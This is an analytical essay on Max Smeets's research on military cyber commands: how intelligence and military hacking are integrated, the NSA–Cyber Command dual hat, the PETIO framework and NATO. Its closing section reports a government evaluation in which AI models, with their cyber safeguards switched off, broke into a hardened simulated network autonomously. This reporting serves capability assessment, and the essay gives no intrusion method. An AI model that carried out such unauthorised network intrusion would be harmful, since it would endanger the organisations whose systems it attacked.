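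A formal mandate achieves little by itself. Smeets writes in the essay that most allies run their commands on a few million a year, which he considers too little. His Dutch study puts the Netherlands, at €10–25 million, near the middle of the alliance. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and they may reflect different years or poor public budget figures. Most of these commands are small in either case, and Crowther still called the development of cyber forces a major issue for the alliance in *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* (July 2026).

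Smeets thinks the smaller allies are on a different path from the United States, not just at an earlier stage of the same one. The clearest difference is in what their forces may do in peacetime. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has followed a doctrine of persistent engagement, which means trying to disrupt opponents continuously, including below the level of an armed attack. The Dutch government was reluctant to give its own command such a role. Persistent engagement gives American operators daily practice that Dutch operators lack, but it can also take them into networks on allied territory. Smeets has proposed that allies agree on when they may carry out effect operations in each other's networks.

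The differences would also matter in a joint war. NATO has no offensive cyber weapons of its own and relies on members to volunteer the effects of theirs. "For NATO, offensive is difficult," an official said in Breaking Defense's *NATO will integrate offensive cyber by member states* (2018). The Netherlands was among the first to sign up. But if the Dutch command offers an attack that depends on MIVD access, an allied commander is relying on an intelligence service that the Dutch Chief of Defence doesn't control. In Norway, the intelligence service itself would have to make the offer. Liebetrau worries that such differences could hamper NATO's cyber operations.

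### One American general, two organisations

The United States joins the NSA and Cyber Command only at the top, through the dual-hat arrangement, in which one person leads both. In 2016, the Obama administration favoured splitting the posts. Ten years later, one person, General Joshua Rudd, still held both, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*.

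The argument for keeping one head is that one person can settle disputes over access that two chiefs might take to the defence secretary or the White House. The organisations also share resources and a campus at Fort Meade in Maryland, so separating them would be expensive. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in 2021 against splitting them "any time soon – if ever". The law professor Robert Chesney had discussed whether to end the arrangement a few months earlier.

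Having one general lead both the NSA and Cyber Command has a drawback, because the person who decides between the two missions is also responsible for both. Cyber Command may never become very good at its own job if the general usually protects the NSA's sources. A general who usually favours attack may lose the country intelligence that nobody outside Fort Meade has argued for keeping. Decisions would take longer with two chiefs, but ministers would hear the case for each mission.

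In a 2021 article, Jon Lindsay described Cyber Command as a military solution to what is largely an intelligence problem. If he is right, making the command fully independent would be a mistake, because it would move the work further from the organisation best suited to it. Keeping the dual hat would not satisfy him either, because the command would still exist and have reasons to treat spying as warfare.

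Having a shared head did not prevent the quarrel Carter described or make the cyber campaign against the Islamic State group quick. Around May 2016, the general in charge of Cyber Command set up a task force called ARES to run the campaign. According to Seto, the task force spent several months on coordination before beginning Operation Glowing Symphony, a worldwide series of cyber operations, in November. A campaign on that scale would have needed agreement from other departments and allies in any case.

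A split would also leave most of the risks Smeets identifies unchanged unless the two organisations stopped sharing tools and access. If they stopped sharing, Cyber Command would have to develop its own, and the Dutch experience shows how difficult that is for a command that starts without access.

Recent changes have concerned the NSA's internal structure more than the dual hat. In September 2026 Rudd told the agency's staff that it would replace its directorates with five mission centres, for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported that the change would probably begin in October. The agency wants its intelligence to reach battlefields faster, an aim Carter would have welcomed. But Matishak found the effect on relations with Cyber Command unclear,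 and his sources expected the NSA's elite hackers to go to the global intelligence centre, not combat support.

Those hackers had already been reorganised once that summer. In July the NSA restored their unit's old name, Tailored Access Operations, and partly reversed a 2016 restructuring that had spread its work across larger directorates. In *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026), a former employee says the 2016 restructuring separated the developers who write the tools from the operators who use them, just when the agency had been bringing them closer together. This is one anonymous recollection, and the speaker admits that there is some nostalgia in the agency for the old unit. Still, it fits Liebetrau's warning about Norway, since the developers and operators all worked for the same agency under the same chief.

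## What the articles contributed to "No Shortcuts"

In the 2017 and 2018 papers, Smeets asked how a state should bring its spies and cyber soldiers together. In *No Shortcuts*, published in May 2022, he starts from the broader question of why most cyber commands seem to do so little. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reports that over 40 states had publicly set up some sort of military cyber command and at least a dozen more planned to, but *No Shortcuts* counts only seven states that have carried out effect operations.

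In a 2020 dissertation on the spread of cyber forces, Jason Blessing counted ten countries with such forces in 2007 and 61 in 2018, 23 of them in NATO. His 2018 total is higher than Smeets's later one because he includes any active-duty military organisation with the capability and authority to conduct cyberspace operations, while Smeets counts commands that governments have announced. Blessing's definition can include a small unit inside another service and presumably one that mainly defends.

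The figure of seven may be too low because it depends on what becomes public. Smeets told Hear This Idea that the best evidence of a state's ability comes from security companies' analyses of its operations, but that they have published hardly any about Western states in the past decade. The companies mainly see what happens in their clients' networks, which are largely Western, while Western states mostly hack elsewhere. They may also not want to expose a counter-terrorism operation by a government that pays them. Even if the true number were twice as high, most of the 40 commands would still not have carried out an effect operation.

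### Unable or not allowed

Smeets's explanation for this inactivity goes well beyond how a state organises its hackers. Some governments doubt that cyberattacks achieve much, and others hold back because of law or international norms. He sorts states by their resources and by the constraints on their operations, which gives four types. Peter Pijpers, the Dutch military scholar, sets them out in his review for Militaire Spectator:

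| | Few constraints | Many constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **Ample resources** | Loose cannon (Russia) | Gentle giant (United States until 2018) |
| **Scarce resources** | Troublemaker (North Korea) | Paper tiger (the Netherlands and many other European states) |

According to Smeets, gentle giants and paper tigers can't achieve strategic effects. This is harder to accept for gentle giants than for paper tigers, because the United States was still a gentle giant when it allegedly sabotaged Natanz. Smeets says in the interview that such an operation then needed the president's approval and involved quite a few lawyers. These constraints didn't stop the most famous American operation, though they may have stopped others.

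Constraints also make the work harder. Smeets compares it to stealing a handbag from a car. On a dark, quiet street, anyone with a hammer can smash the window of any car with a bag in it. Stealing one particular bag at 2 pm from a moving car with a given licence plate requires planning, information and probably several people. States with few constraints can often settle for the first kind of theft, but a Western command usually has to attempt the second and show beforehand that nobody else will get hurt. The states with the most restrictions therefore need the most skill, which helps explain why a small budget and a strict mandate work so badly together.

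### Five things a cyber force needs

Smeets breaks down what a cyber force needs into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure, or PETIO for short.

Smeets puts people first. A force needs developers, testers, system administrators and specialists who look for software flaws, but also strategists, lawyers and analysts who know the target's language and culture. He warns that without strategists, US Cyber Command could wipe an Iranian oil company's servers without changing Iranian foreign policy. Lawyers helped write the mission checklist and the authorisation process for Operation Glowing Symphony, the American campaign against the Islamic State group. Some operations also need a person on site. At Natanz, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic helped collect the intelligence that Stuxnet's developers used to update it. Few cyber commands can recruit a mole inside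 a nuclear plant, which is one of the better arguments for working with an intelligence service.

People, which the framework ranks as most important, are also the hardest part for outsiders to judge. A count of fighter jets gives at least a rough idea of an air force's strength, but 500 hackers may be worth less than 50 good ones. Smeets says that many members of Germany's seemingly large command essentially do IT work.

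An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software or hardware. Smeets thinks known flaws are often as useful to a military as the zero-days that get most of the attention, because a vendor needs time to write a patch and its customers need time to install it. Vendors of industrial control systems take 150 days on average to produce a patch. The hackers who caused a second Ukrainian blackout, in December 2016, used a known flaw in the grid's protective equipment. Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's elite hackers, said of large networks that "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days.

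In the interview, Smeets went further and called exploits perhaps the least important element. His interviewer objected that WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most destructive attacks on record, relied on an exploit leaked from American intelligence. Smeets agreed that the damage would probably have been more limited without the leak, but said that plenty of serious attacks used no zero-day. Both points can be true, because a state can probably get into one particular ministry with patience and a known flaw, while an attacker who wants to hit thousands of organisations at once gains far more from a rare exploit.

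The toolset is the supporting software that operators need to use an exploit. Pijpers notes that the tools are often existing programs, sometimes ones the opponent uses, because these attract less attention.

Infrastructure comes in two kinds. Attackers use control infrastructure, such as servers and domain names, during an operation and usually have to discard it once the operation fails. Preparatory infrastructure, such as cyber ranges and databases of possible targets, stays useful for years. Smeets cites the cost of infrastructure to argue against the belief that attacking is cheap. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 American election. That is very little for a state, so the argument is stronger for preparatory infrastructure, especially ranges that have to resemble an actual target.

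### Where integration fits in

"No Shortcuts" returns to the two papers' argument in its discussion of organisational structure, the last of the five elements. According to Jake Sepich's review for American University, the book argues that integration combines resources and knowledge, but also blurs the line between military operations and espionage, makes exposure more likely and may bring the security dilemma into cyberspace. These are most of the benefits and risks described in the papers. Sepich doesn't mention cyber mission creep, though he may not have had room for it.

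Integration was the whole subject of the papers, but it explains less of the problem in "No Shortcuts". In the book, a state can organise its spies and soldiers sensibly and still fail because it can't find the right people, can't afford a decent cyber range or won't authorise operations. Smeets's essay on the book has sections on people, exploits and infrastructure but none on organisational structure.

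Smeets still considered integration important. In the interview, he named close integration between the military and the intelligence services as one of the better signs of a capable force, because it can give people a daily mission. His example was the UK's National Cyber Force. He dismissed indices of cyber power, results in international exercises and offers of cyber effects to NATO as signs of capability. In 2017, he had treated knowledge as one of three benefits of integration, but by the time of the interview it had become the main one because he had come to see people as the scarcest resource.

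This makes the case for integration easier to defend, but also narrower. If the main value of integration is regular practice, a government could get some of that value in other ways, especially by giving the command work to do in peacetime.

### The experience curve

Practice is also the subject of the book's sixth chapter, on how cyber forces improve. Smeets uses the experience curve, which business strategists developed in the 1960s when they found that a firm's cost per unit tends to fall by a steady percentage each time its total output doubles. According to Sepich, Smeets identifies three sources of improvement: people get better at a task by repeating it, organisations become more effective as they grow, and technological advances make new things possible.

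An example with invented numbers, not from the book, shows how a narrow mandate affects the first source. Suppose each doubling of experience cuts the effort an operation takes by 20%. An intelligence service on its 64th operation has gone through six doublings and needs only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the effort its first one took. A command that may act only in wartime would need the full effort for its first operation, and would have to carry it out during a war against an opponent who is expecting an attack.

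Real experience accumulates less neatly than in the example, because skills fade and targets differ. Still, the example shows why barring the Dutch command from peacetime operations has been so damaging. The ban also makes it harder for the command to grow, because without operations it has little to show when it asks for more money. Pijpers concludes that the command will remain a paper tiger as long as the ban lasts.

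Smeets says Russia's hackers, by contrast, have real "combat experience", which some NATO units lack completely. But Pijpers repeats Smeets's observation that an attack also unintentionally gives the victim knowledge. By studying Russian operations since 2014, Ukrainians learned how the attackers worked and organised their defences accordingly. A state that gains experience by attacking an opponent may therefore find that opponent much harder to attack when it matters.

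### What reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly liked *No Shortcuts*. Hurst, its British publisher, quotes praise on its page for the book from Emily Goldman of US Cyber Command, who hoped it would temper both fears and expectations, and from Jon Lindsay, who wrote that Smeets "demolishes" the myth that cyberattacks are cheap and easy. Publishers choose favourable quotes, but Pijpers, who had no such motive, welcomed a theory based on cyberspace itself rather than borrowed from law, international relations or public administration. He also liked that Smeets studied the Netherlands, since most scholars study the United States, Russia, China or North Korea. Sepich praised the interviews and case studies but thought the book might be difficult for readers without a technical background.

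Bryan Nakayama's (2023) review in *International Affairs* makes the most relevant criticism for the question of integration. He found the book insightful but wanted detailed comparisons of how different states organise their forces, and a deeper look at the sociology of cyber operations. Smeets would need such comparisons to show that integrated states do better than divided ones, and he had called for comparative studies himself in 2017. His later work on the Dutch command can't fill that gap because it adds detail about only one country.

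The sociological point also matters, because an organisation chart can't show how a unit reconciles military routine with the improvisation that hacking needs, or whether this gets easier or harder when spies join.

Sepich doubts the cyber security dilemma and also disagrees with Smeets about sharing capabilities between states. Smeets thinks a transfer makes sense only if both states agree on how to use what they share and the recipient can't turn it against the provider. He therefore thinks it's usually better to help a partner develop its own skills. Sepich replies that allies could safely share exploits for software that mainly their adversaries use. His example is NotPetya, which Russian hackers spread through accounting software popular in Ukraine. The example weakens his argument, because NotPetya spread around the world, did billions of dollars of damage and even hit Russian organisations,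 which suggests that Smeets was right to be cautious.

### What AI makes cheaper

The sixth chapter ends by discussing AI, which could help a force improve but could also do harm. Sepich agrees with Smeets that states should introduce new techniques slowly, because many algorithms are black boxes and could cause damage their users didn't expect.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Smeets mentioned clips he had seen that day of Mark Zuckerberg predicting that AI would do the work of a mid-level engineer, which dates the conversation to about January 2025. He was ambivalent about how much AI would help to find exploits and worried more about criminals, who could now quickly make sense of gigabytes of stolen data in a language they didn't speak. Asked what would change his mind, he said that an AI able to write code for a software company could also write malware for a cyber command. Once commands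 used such systems frequently and had the infrastructure to test the results, cyber operations would be "qualitatively different". Virtual Routes' *The role of AI in global politics and security* (2026) announces that the organisation, which Smeets co-directs, has devoted its autumn and winter 2026 colloquium to AI, with autonomous cyber operations among the subjects.

The technical half of his condition now looks close to met. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*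 (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. Active defenders may make a large difference. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from Anthropic, had struggled against a hardened network with active defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to the new result.

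The second half of Smeets's condition, frequent use inside cyber commands, is harder to judge. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command has dedicated money for AI for the first time this year, and that in April it was using the money to pilot commercial models. These pilots are an early step towards the routine use Smeets had in mind.

AI helps with some PETIO elements much more than others. Models can find flaws and write code, which makes exploits and tools easier to produce and much of people's technical work easier to do. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI will make cyber operations more strategically useful mainly by relieving the shortage of human experts. He expects it to have unequal effects on the other two obstacles he names, predicting what an attack will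 do and dealing with complex secrecy rules. Smeets includes people other than hackers, and AI can do only some of their work. A model can translate documents for an analyst, but it can't pose as a mechanic at Natanz or take legal responsibility for an attack.

Infrastructure falls somewhere in between. Fifty dollars of computing is a trivial expense, but using a model to sabotage one particular plant still requires a realistic copy to test on, and for Stuxnet that meant real centrifuges. Getting into a network is also only part of an effect operation, because a commander needs a chosen effect at a chosen time, which is harder to achieve.

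AI doesn't change mandate or command. Even if the Dutch command had GPT-6.2 Astra, the law would still forbid it to explore a foreign network in peacetime. AI gives states more resources without loosening their constraints, so among Smeets's four types it could turn a paper tiger into a gentle giant and a troublemaker into a loose cannon. Only the second change would make a state attack more. These changes could happen fairly soon if the best models spread. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download trailed the leading ones by six to ten months. It has since found a smaller gap, but doesn't know whether the downloadable models will match the most recent advances.

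AI could also weaken one argument for integration, because a command that can get technical skill from a model has less need to learn it from spies. It would still need them for the access they build up in peacetime, their sources inside the target, and their judgement about which machines are worth attacking.
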